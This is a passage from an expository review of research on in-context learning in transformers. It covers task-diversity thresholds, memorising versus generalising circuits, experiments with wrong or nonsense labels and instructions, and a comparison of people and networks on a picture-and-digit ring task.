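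Both systems apply Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. Even the ridge learner could be described as recognising one slope out of infinitely many. The useful distinction is whether the prior gives the new task any probability, and the ridge learner's prior still gives none to a curve.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with these two kinds of predictor in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Before training, they fixed a set of linear functions with eight coefficients each. Every training sequence contained up to 16 examples of one function from the set, with new inputs and new noise. The network could therefore memorise the functions but not the sequences. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, however many functions the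 set contained.

The recogniser that knows exactly the training functions has the lowest possible error on the training data, however many functions there are. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer closely matched this recogniser and did poorly on new functions. With more, it began to differ from the recogniser and did much better on new functions. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even on new functions midway between two training functions.

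The error on new functions fell gradually, without a sudden jump in performance at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training the network on more sequences per function. This brought its predictions closer to the recogniser's when the number of functions was below the threshold, and closer to those of ridge regression when it was above. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. In a smaller, four-layer network it lay between 2,048 and 4,096, and training that network four times as long did not move it.

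At the threshold, the recogniser was still significantly worse than ridge regression on new functions. It should have done well if the tens of thousands of stored functions covered the space so that any new function lay close to one of them. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network had stored the functions only approximately, which would help with nearby ones. They replaced each of the recogniser's stored functions with a range of similar functions and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this version of the recogniser. These comparisons are the best evidence that the network had learned a general method, which gave it a higher training error than the recogniser would have had.

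The threshold also rose much more slowly than the number of functions needed to cover the space of possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. In a larger, 12-layer network, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ for functions with eight coefficients, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, so it grew about in proportion to the number of coefficients. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but made performance worse. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a network with more capacity can memorise more.

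The new functions in these tests came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training functions. Crossing the threshold therefore lets a network learn new tasks from that distribution, but it doesn't remove the failures on rescaled inputs that other researchers found in line-fitting networks.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a reason why training can produce a strategy that fits the training data less well than memorising does. Memorising, they argue, is more complex, and a network switches to it only once it has seen enough data to justify the complexity. They tested this on line fitting, on a classification task, and on a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the proportions of each type.

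In their model, the network's prediction is a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorising predictor's file has to include every training task, so it grows with the number of tasks. α, β and γ are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour.

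Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the first term can overtake it, and the network starts to memorise. More training tasks delay this in two ways. They make the memorising predictor more complex, and they reduce its advantage because a large set of tasks looks more like the full distribution. If we set the log-odds to zero, the time of the switch is

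N* = [ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)/(γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the training needed. In the urn task, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, as the model predicts, although the last two measurements did not fit the predicted curve.

With only three constants per setting, the model explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for line fitting and matched 92% of their answers in classification, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to set the constants. However, they chose settings in which two strategies account for almost all of the behaviour, and they tested the fit on sequences from the training tasks rather than from new tasks. File size is also only a rough measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to carry out.

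The two papers disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that further training moves the network towards the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many urn tasks drift slowly towards memorising. On their account, the threshold may be a delay that becomes too long to observe. The threshold could still be permanent in practice, because N* goes to infinity if the two predictors become indistinguishable on the training data.

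They also disagree about whether to call the general method Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be Bayesian if one includes a preference for simple strategies. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, because both groups agree on what the network computes.

### Two circuits in one network

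Gibson and colleagues traced both strategies inside their two-layer transformer, which either counts how often one symbol follows another or identifies which of its memorised sources produced the sequence. With fewer than about 94 sources in training, the network memorised them and never learned to count pairs of symbols. With between about 94 and 7,000, it learned to count and later switched to memorising. Above about 7,000, they expect it to keep counting indefinitely. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how steeply the delay before memorising increased, and another method gave about 5,000.

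The counting strategy uses an induction head. The first attention layer records at each position which symbol came just before it. The second layer finds the positions whose preceding symbol matches the current symbol and averages the symbols at those positions. This gives how often each symbol has followed the current one, without any stored information about the source.

Memorising uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The network encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols and averages these codes over the whole sequence to produce a task vector, a single list of numbers that identifies the source. The last block combines this vector with the current symbol to retrieve the stored probabilities. To test this, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one source and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence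 from another. The network then predicted according to the first source. This intervention is better evidence than a probe could provide because it changed the output as expected.

Their experiments suggest that the lower threshold comes from a race between counting and memorising during training. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many sources there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more. Whichever circuit predicts well first receives most of the later training, and the other stalls. When the researchers slowed the formation of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the source, the threshold rose tenfold. With 94 sources, some networks learned to count early and others did not learn to count at all during the experiment, although they differed only in their random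 starting point.

The upper threshold seems to exist because the last block of the network can turn only a limited number of different task vectors into the right probabilities.

A model can use a task vector without merely memorising its training sources. Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced model with only the recognition circuit. When trained on many sources and given a large enough task vector, about 100 numbers for the 100 possible pairs of symbols, it made nearly optimal predictions for new sources. The same circuit can therefore support recognition or learning, depending on the training.

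### Why in-context learning can fade

If a network eventually comes to rely on memorising, it should lose its earlier ability to learn from context. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports this loss in networks trained on handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each prompt contained eight labelled characters and an unlabelled one. Three of the eight were other drawings of the unlabelled character, so the network could copy their label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead.

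To test in-context learning, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy rose well above chance (50%), peaked and then declined, while the error on the training data continued to fall. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper networks did not keep the ability for longer. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights appeared to prevent it.

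*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), the later work on the cause, used a network with only two attention layers. The network ended up using memorised pairings to choose among the labels in the prompt, which differs from ordinary recall. If the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. If the correct label was there, even next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a prompt, the network's answers matched the prompt at first and the memorised pairings later in training.

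Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, which copies a label from the prompt to the output. The researchers confirmed this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, whose behaviour hardly changed except in versions from the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, which initially passed information from each character to the label after it, as an induction head requires, and later stopped doing so.

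The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if it doesn't last. The final strategy develops slowly, and in doing so builds a component that in-context learning can use. In-context learning then dominates until the final strategy displaces it. However, in-context learning persisted when the unlabelled image was identical to one of the examples, instead of another drawing of the same character.

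### What carries over to language models

All of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, which limits what we can conclude from them about large language models. The exact thresholds don't transfer. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them. Scale also has opposing effects. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorise more readily, which would make a large model more prone to recognition, but its training text is also far more varied. We can't tell from these small experiments which effect is larger.

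Some parts of the account have support from experiments closer to language models. Singh and colleagues repeated their 2023 experiment, replacing the images with the numerical representations of words and word pieces from four LLaMA models. Whenever in-context learning emerged, it faded again, and sooner than with images. The effect is therefore not limited to images, but LLaMA supplied only the inputs, and the network that learned from them was still small and trained from scratch. The result is most relevant to developers who train small models for much longer than usual, because they could not tell from a falling training error that the ability was disappearing.

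Researchers have also reported induction heads and task vectors in large language models. According to Gibson and colleagues, nobody had yet traced the circuit that produces task vectors in those models, so it could differ from the one in their network.

Other work applies the Bayesian account directly to larger models. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an analysis by Bigelow and colleagues that treats in-context learning in a practical setting as a choice between Bayesian models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account for large-scale settings that also covers activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations directly. However, a good Bayesian fit would not show whether a model recognises or learns, because the recogniser and the ridge learner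 in the example above are both Bayesian.

Pan and colleagues still provide the more direct evidence, having found both task recognition and task learning in large language models. But they compared already trained models without varying the number of training tasks, so their results cannot show whether a diversity threshold was responsible.

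## Examples with wrong labels and unfamiliar formal tasks

Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model on a different number of tasks, but they can easily change the examples in its prompt. If a model only recognises the task, scrambling the labels in the examples should barely matter, because it can still identify the task from the inputs. If the model works out the rule from the examples, wrong labels should lead it to wrong answers.

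### The logic of the label test

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with labels, followed by a fifth review, "A joy from start to finish", for the model to label. An experimenter can label the four examples in several ways:

| Review | True | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Two hours of boredom" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
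| "I would happily watch it again" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "The plot makes no sense" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| *Answer to the fifth review from recognition alone* | positive | positive | positive | "positive", or a guess between foo and bar |
| *Answer to the fifth review from the examples alone* | positive | no consistent answer | negative | foo |

True labels can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict "positive". Random labels carry no information about which label goes with which kind of review, because half are right and half are wrong. A model that still answers correctly must be relying on its training, so it did not need the labels, though it might still be able to use them.

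Meaningless labels avoid the conflict that flipped labels create between training and the examples, because nothing in training links "foo" to cheerful reviews. The model has to get that link from the prompt. In Pan and colleagues' terms, a model given random labels can rely only on task recognition, while a model given meaningless labels also needs some task learning.

A model that can already distinguish praise from complaint only has to infer which meaningless label goes with each. Success with such labels therefore shows that a model can attach a new name to an old category, but not that it can learn a new category.

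### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

According to Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models rely more on the format of the examples than on the content of the labels. The finding became a standard argument for the recognition reading, and it agrees with the theorem by Wies and colleagues, in which the inputs alone can identify the task.

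According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Yoo and colleagues soon qualified this result, also in 2022, by showing that how inputs were paired with labels mattered considerably under different experimental conditions and performance measures.

Liu's own experiments show how much the effect of random labels can vary between models. In one, small models labeled descriptions of animals as "dog", "cat", "bird" or "fish" after seeing eight examples. With balanced, correct labels in the examples, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B both scored 78%. With random labels, Llama's score fell only to 73%, but Pythia's fell to 46%, a 32-point drop that a test of Llama alone would have missed. Guessing would give 25%, so both models were still using what they had learned about animals in pretraining.

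Wei and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes. Niu, Dutta and colleagues summarise the main result in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025): smaller models relied heavily on the usual meaning of the labels, while large models could also classify with labels unrelated to the task. When Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, the larger models could set aside the usual meaning and follow the examples. This fits the finding by Pan and colleagues (2023) that task learning appears as models grow, while task recognition does not improve.

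Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that the labels affected the predictions, but preferences from training persisted even when the examples contradicted them. A conventional learning algorithm would eventually lose such preferences if it had enough consistent data.

The first result suggested that labels hardly matter. Later results showed that labels do matter, more so in larger models, but do not fully replace the prior. The findings are compatible because a model can do well by falling back on training when a prompt contains no usable information about the labels, and still use the labels when they are informative.

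### When the labels in the prompt override their meaning

Liu's main experiment, from May 2026, produced the opposite of the random-label result. It used six base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model preferred "dog" to "cat" more than 12% of the time, and four never did.

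When Liu used prompts with balanced labels for comparison, accuracy on the dog descriptions was between 51% and 86%. Three of the models scored below 57%, little better than chance, so their fall to zero is less dramatic than it looks. The clearest case is the largest model, Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%. A single example with the other label raised its accuracy to 42%.

Whether this is a failure is debatable. Someone who sees eight items in a row labeled "cat" could reasonably conclude that the task is to write "cat". Liu acknowledges that, under the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, eight identical labels are strong evidence for such a task.

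Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb), so that there was no single label to copy. The four models tested still gave these five words 42–67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and return to the ordinary answer. But the examples do show that labels in this task are made up, and a Bayesian learner whose prior includes such tasks would also expect another made-up label. The result therefore rules out only a version of the Bayesian account with a narrow set of tasks.

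Liu's conclusion that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers seems too strong when the labels are ordinary words. In the four-animal task, one set of prompts used "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels but never "dog". When "dog" was the right answer, Llama-3.2-1B still gave it a probability of 0.35 and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.41, compared with 0.56 and 0.82 when "dog" was among the labels. Only Pythia-1B came close to excluding it, at 0.04.

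A weaker version of Liu's conclusion explains both this experiment and the random-label results. The labels in the prompt make some answers much more likely, and the model then chooses among them partly by its prior. Random labels usually leave both "positive" and "negative" in the prompt, so the model can still use its prior to pick the right one. When every example has the same label, the prompt contains no other label to choose.

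Liu also read an answer from each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when all the examples had the other label, but the upper layers reversed this. In Pythia-1B, Liu took the attention activations from a prompt with correct labels and inserted them at three layers while the network processed the misleading prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, nearly the same as the 0.443 that the correct prompt produced. The intervention shows that these layers carry the effect of the labels. It also makes it unlikely that missing information caused the wrong answers, because the network contained what it needed for the right one.

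### A formal definition of learning

Tests with film reviews and animals rely on distinctions that the model has already learned, and may also rely on memorised text. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that adding examples to a prompt usually brings out more memorised training data, and that the inputs without their labels contribute most to this. Where examples improved performance, it was strongly correlated with memorisation. This is another reason why wrong labels might do little harm. The correlation doesn't show that memorisation caused the improvement, but it makes familiar test material a poor basis for claims about learning.

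De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, avoided familiar material and began from a formal definition. It adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner f sees examples drawn from a distribution P, and its error on a set of examples is the share that it labels wrongly. The learner has learned the task if, for a set E drawn from any other distribution Q over the same kind of inputs,

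Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are both between 0 and ½. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner must make no more than 10% errors on at least 95% of test sets.

The definition does not restrict how the learner stores examples. A language model with fixed weights, together with the examples in its prompt, is also a function from inputs to labels, so one can ask whether it meets the condition. This is what de Wynter means by calling in-context learning mathematically a form of learning. The argument only makes it a candidate, and experiments are needed to measure how well it learns.

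The test is strict because Q may differ from P. In the usual form of PAC learning, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, whatever that distribution is. The new version demands much more, although De Wynter describes it as only a change of notation. Under this definition, someone who can tell cats from dogs in photographs but not in pencil drawings has not learned the difference.

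De Wynter notes that theories of learning in psychology and education broadly agree on the looser behavioural definition, which most successful in-context learning would satisfy. The comparison excludes theories that also require retention, because in-context learning cannot meet that requirement.

### Nine unfamiliar tasks

De Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE. Each made 1.89 million predictions on nine artificial tasks, with 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples in the prompt. A program generated the inputs, which were strings, mazes and graphs with as little natural language as possible. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items so that a model that had learned the true rule would score about 95%, and a much higher score would suggest memorisation.

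Some prompts contained only examples, and others added a description of the task or the formal rules that define it. In automated prompt optimisation, the model improved its own instructions using separate data. With chain-of-thought prompts, it wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

Eight of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. For each of these tasks, the table gives the best average across models, in per cent, first with ordinary prompts and then with nonsense instructions. De Wynter reports two slightly different averages for two of the tasks, so the table includes both. The last column gives the best result from three conventional machine-learning methods, where de Wynter ran them.

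| Task | Question | Ordinary prompts | Nonsense instructions | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Does a string of 0s and 1s have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Pattern matching | Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Reversal | Is the second half of a string the first half backwards? | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| Stack | Does a series of push and pop operations turn one string into another? | 73 | 56 | 72 |
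| Vending machine | Does the final balance match the payments and purchases? | 81–83 | 78 | 84 |
| Maze completion | Do a few moves join two parts of a path? | 77 | 74 | none |
| Maze solution | Do the moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63 | 54 | none |
| Hamiltonian path | Does a path visit every point of a network exactly once? | 85–89 | 68 | none |

In the ninth task, the model had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it. The best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped.

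Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples. Average accuracy was usually highest with 50 or 100 examples, many more than "few-shot" suggests, and the differences between models shrank as examples were added. We would expect this if the models were getting information about the rule from the examples.

Part of the increase came from the models picking up the answer format, which is closer to task recognition than to learning. In maze completion, prompts with examples but no instructions gave an average of 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing would give about 50% on this balanced yes-or-no test. The score of 9% was lower because many answers were in a form that de Wynter's program could not read, and it counted them as wrong. The rise from chance level to 77% is therefore better evidence of learning than the rise from 9% to chance level.

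The conventional methods did better than the average language model on three of the five tasks on which de Wynter tested them. But they trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models had at most 100 in the prompt. The best individual language model outperformed the conventional methods on every task except parity. On the stack task, GPT-4o reached 92%, 20 points above the best conventional method.

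De Wynter puts more weight on the differences between tasks. Computer scientists classify tasks of this kind by the simplest machine that can solve them. Pattern matching and maze solution are both in the class that can be solved by a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Yet their best averages differ by 31 points. De Wynter takes this as a sign that in-context learning does not generalise well across tasks.

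This inference is weaker than it looks, because two tasks in the same formal class can need very different numbers of states, and a transformer does not work like a finite automaton. People would also find it easier to spot "abcabb" in a line of letters than to trace a path through a maze written as text, but we would not conclude that they learn only one of the two rules.

De Wynter also ran five of the tasks on a language model with random weights. It produced gibberish and scored zero on all of them, no matter how many examples it received. So in-context learning on unfamiliar material still depends on training, even if the training did not include the particular rule.

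### Nonsense instructions

De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words and kept the examples the same to test whether the instructions' wording mattered. In an illustration from TechTalks (2025), a description of a string-labelling task became "Every zumpus is a shumpus. Polly is a lorpus."

With few examples, the models did very badly on these prompts, sometimes scoring zero. They improved quickly with more examples, and with 50 or 100 their scores nearly matched those from the best ordinary prompts on parity, pattern matching, the vending machine and maze completion. De Wynter reports a match on most of the other tasks too, allowing for the spread between models, but the average scores on those tasks were further apart, by 17 points on the stack task and about 20 on the Hamiltonian path task.

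The four close matches are good evidence against one form of the recognition reading, in which the model looks up a stored task by its description. A description about zumpuses cannot identify a stored task, so the model must be getting the task from the examples. But it could still be recognising a stored task from those examples, since parity and substring search are common computer science exercises and probably appear in the training data of all four models.

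A probability argument explains why bad instructions matter less as examples are added. The instructions contribute a fixed amount of evidence about the task, while each example adds more. Suppose the instructions make a wrong task 1,000 times as probable as the right one, and each example doubles the odds of the right task over the wrong one. Ten examples favour the right task by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, which slightly outweighs the instructions. Twenty favour it by about a million to one.

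Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, turned this idea into a theorem in October 2026. They call an instruction "unsupported" if the training data never paired it with the intended task. For instance, a speaker of Indian English may write "please revert" to mean "please reply", while a model has mostly seen "revert" used for undoing a change in code. For a task from training and one unsupported instruction, they proved a bound on how far the model's prediction can be from that of someone who knows the task:

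difference ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

N is the number of examples, α depends on how clearly they distinguish the right task from its closest competitor, and β includes a fixed penalty from the instruction. The last term, ε, accounts for the difference between the real model and the theory's ideal predictor. More examples reduce the first term exponentially but may not reduce ε.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the ideal predictor extends its behaviour smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones, so that an unfamiliar instruction counts as a finite amount of misleading evidence. Under strict Bayesian reasoning, an instruction with zero probability under the right task would rule that task out, regardless of the number of examples. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the training distribution alone does not determine how the predictor extends its behaviour. Their assumption is plausible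 for a neural network, which gives some output for any input, but the theorem can't establish how large ε is in a given model.

A strange term in the instruction counts as a single piece of misleading evidence even if it is repeated with every example, but if the term changes each time, the misleading evidence can grow with the number of examples. In the illustration above, a new term that halves the odds each time would cancel the benefit of each new example.

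Tong and colleagues treat tasks outside the training data differently. A model that chooses among known tasks can never select such a task, but it may still carry it out as a series of known steps, as with the "bridge" prompt. Errors accumulate across the steps, so one unreliable step can make the result wrong. The theory assumes the breakdown into steps and does not explain how a model would find it. This is the main difficulty for the question of learning, because a model that has to infer a combined rule from examples must first discover which steps to combine.

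### Test data unlike the examples

De Wynter's strictest test used new inputs that differed increasingly from the examples. A program generated the inputs by choosing each next symbol or move according to set probabilities. De Wynter changed these probabilities in four stages, by up to 0.85, and made a separate test set for each stage.

For every kind of ordinary prompt, accuracy fell on average as the difference grew. The decline was mostly slight, but it was nearly three times as steep for chain-of-thought prompts as for optimised instructions, which were the next most sensitive kind. GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the four models, and reversal was the most sensitive task.

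Chain-of-thought prompts also gave the best average on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter suggests that these prompts help a model adapt to the examples it sees but tie it more closely to the features of those examples. On this view, a model learning in context mostly picks up statistical regularities in the prompt and only partly learns the rule behind them. De Wynter therefore concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

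The evidence for this is mixed because changing the probabilities often made the inputs longer. The average string grew from 40 to 179 characters in pattern matching and from 86 to 567 in reversal. A model that had found the correct rule could still make more mistakes when applying it to a string six times as long, as a person would. The particular sensitivity of reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether the models had learned the rule. Parity is a fairer test because its strings still averaged 17 or 18 characters.

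The conventional methods also got worse on shifted data in every task except parity. By de Wynter's definition, then, decision trees and small neural networks also failed to learn most of these tasks, although nobody doubts that they are learning algorithms. Failing to meet the definition is therefore not unique to in-context learning.

### Copying and counting through training

Niu and colleagues reached a similar intermediate position with simpler tasks and a different kind of evidence. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model at many points during training, so Niu and colleagues could see when each ability appeared. They also tested fully trained Llama models with up to eight billion weights.

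Four of their tasks used random sequences of tokens, which are extremely unlikely to appear in any training text:

- copying, where a random sequence appears, then some unrelated tokens, then the same sequence again without its last token, which the model has to supply;
- copying with gaps, where different random tokens interrupt the sequence each time;
- word content, where the label depends on which of several tokens appears in the input;
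- word index, where the answer is always the token at the same position, as in "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane".

On a typical version of the copying task, Pythia with 160 million weights scored 52%, and every larger Pythia model scored at least 98%. The models must have a general copying ability of the kind that induction heads provide, because memorised sequences can't explain these scores.

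Performance on the other tasks varied much more. When ten random tokens interrupted a ten-token sequence, the 12-billion-weight model's score fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. On the word-index task with four tokens, it scored 78% when the answer was the first token and 90% when it was the last. For the second and third tokens it scored 22% and 30%, about what it would get by picking one of the four at random. It did this poorly even though "write the second word" is a very simple rule and the model copies almost perfectly.

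Niu and colleagues also found that copying accuracy depended on which tokens they used. They could not count how often each token appeared in the training data, so they estimated this from its position in the model's vocabulary. The usual method of building a vocabulary adds common character sequences first, so later tokens tend to be rarer. Accuracy was lower for rarer tokens in every model. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between vocabulary position and accuracy was about −0.76.

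This contradicts the claim by Olsson and colleagues (2022) that models can complete a repeated pattern "regardless of what A and B are". A symbolic algorithm for copying would treat all symbols alike. Niu and colleagues therefore conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a full symbolic algorithm.

Checkpoints saved during training show how the dependence on frequency developed. At step 512, the largest model could hardly copy. By step 1,000 it could copy some sequences, mostly of common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 143,000 steps. The gap was similar across model sizes. The ability to translate single words between languages, which combines a pattern in the prompt with stored knowledge, developed much later and more gradually.

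Accuracy was lower on rare tokens but did not disappear. If the ability had worked only on familiar tokens, it would have looked like memorisation. The results could also come from a general copying procedure that reads some of its inputs poorly. People make more mistakes copying an unfamiliar script than their own, although they follow the same rule for both. Niu and colleagues have good evidence against an exact symbolic algorithm, but weaker evidence against an approximate one. The same difficulty arises when the line-fitting networks receive inputs outside their training range.

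### Which results depend on the models

An older model's successes are better evidence about later models than its failures are. If GPT-4o could find a rule from examples under nonsense instructions, later and stronger models probably can too, but they may succeed at reversal even if GPT-4o failed at it.

The failures De Wynter reports are particularly hard to extend to current systems. The experiment left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Except with chain-of-thought prompts, the models tested could produce at most three tokens, so they had to judge the parity of a string or the validity of a path almost at once, without writing out intermediate steps. Low accuracy under this limit may mean that the models could not carry out a rule in one step, rather than that they could not infer it.

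De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still have difficulty with complex tasks, shifted inputs and consistency between related tasks. The chain-of-thought results give this some support, because those prompts allowed up to 1,024 tokens and were still the most sensitive to shifted data. However, the comparison is only a rough guide, because the prompts gave the model a fixed series of steps to follow, while a reasoning model can choose its own steps and check its answer against the examples.

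Liu's results probably depend even more on the kind of model. In one instruction-trained Llama model, putting the prompt into the usual chat format reduced the effect of identical labels to 18 points. An instruction-trained Qwen model instead did better with the misleading examples. De Wynter also tested GPT-4o on all the yes-or-no tasks with prompts in which every example had a negative label. Average accuracy was higher than with the usual mix of labels, although it varied more. Most of those prompts also described the task, so GPT-4o had another source of information about the possible answers.

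Niu and colleagues argue that larger models and longer training would not remove the limits they found, because the gaps stayed constant within the Pythia family, but their Llama results give some reason for caution. When ten random tokens interrupted the sequence, Llama-3.2-1B scored 89%, while a Pythia model with nominally the same number of weights scored 56%. Llama was much worse at picking out the first of four tokens, scoring 35% to Pythia's 72%. Differences in training can evidently shift these limits substantially in either direction without a change in model size.

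## People and transformers trained on the same picture-and-number task

The experiments described so far tested either people or networks. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) tested both, giving the same unfamiliar task to 530 people and several types of small neural network. People and transformers both memorised answers when the training pictures repeated often, and found a general rule when the pictures varied. The study found closely matching behaviour, but it provides much weaker evidence that people and transformers learn by the same mechanism.

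### The ring task

On each trial, a participant saw a picture in the centre of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven digits. During training, the ring always included one copy of the central picture, and the correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from that copy. The researchers told participants that a completely reliable rule existed, but not what it was, and showed them the correct digit after every answer.

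Suppose the ring reads, clockwise: dog, 4, car, 7, tree, 2, boat, 9, cake, 1, horse, 5, lamp, 3. If the central picture is the car, the answer is 2, three steps clockwise past the 7 and the tree. The 7 next to the car is the answer for the dog.

A participant could do well in training in two ways. One was to discover the rule. The other was to ignore the ring and memorise that the car goes with 2, because each picture kept its digit throughout training. Three kinds of test, all without feedback, distinguished the two strategies:

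| Test | Central picture | Ring | Answer from the rule | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures | Never seen before | Contains a copy | The digit three steps on | None |
| Remembered pictures | Seen in training | Contains no copy | None | The digit from training |
| Conflict | Seen in training | Contains a copy, with a different digit three steps on | The new digit | The digit from training |

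There were ten possible digits, so guessing would be correct 10% of the time. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield call using the rule "in-context learning" and using memory "in-weights learning".

The ring task involves in-context learning only in a narrow sense. People and networks both learned the three-step rule gradually, from feedback in training. At test, the ring supplies only the pairing of a new picture with a digit. In the "bridge" prompt, by contrast, the rule itself has to come from the context. The ring task therefore measures whether a learner can apply a rule it already knows to new material, not whether it can infer a new rule from a few examples.

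### How often the pictures repeat

The idea of changing how often items repeat comes from earlier work on networks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) started from two features of ordinary language. A few words are very common and most are rare, and rare words come in bursts. For example, a surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for months.

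The researchers trained transformers on handwritten characters with fixed labels and assigned random labels in the test prompts, as in the later experiment by Singh and colleagues. Their test characters had never appeared in training. The networks could use the context on these new characters only if their training had included both bursts and many rare characters. In-context learning improved as the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again with 12,800, which the researchers made by rotating and mirroring the originals. It also improved when the same character could have several labels, or when the drawings of it varied more. In most of these experiments, recall of the training characters got worse as in-context learning got better.

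The ring task uses the same rule throughout and varies only the pictures, whereas the task-diversity experiments varied the number of functions or sources that generated the sequences.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield controlled repetition with a single number, the exponent α. The share of training trials that show the *k*-th most frequent picture is proportional to

1/k^α

At α = 0 every picture was equally likely, and each of 150 pictures appeared once over the 150 training trials. At α = 1 the most frequent picture appeared 25 times, the next 13 times and the third 9 times. At α = 2 these counts were 92, 23 and 11. At α = 4 there were three pictures, which appeared 139, 9 and 2 times.

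About 30 people trained at each of these four values. By the end of training they were about 86% correct on average, and α made no detectable difference. The tests without feedback revealed a large one (the figures for transformers are approximate):

| Test | People, α = 0 | People, α = 4 | Transformers, α = 0 | Transformers, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures (rule) | 85.7% | 17.0% | 100% | 10% |
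| Remembered pictures (recall) | 7.3% | 97.4% | 10% | 100% |

The reversal came at around α = 1 in both people and transformers. People showed the same pattern on the conflict trials, answering by the rule after varied training and increasingly from memory after repetitive training. A preregistered replication with 120 new participants confirmed the main effects.

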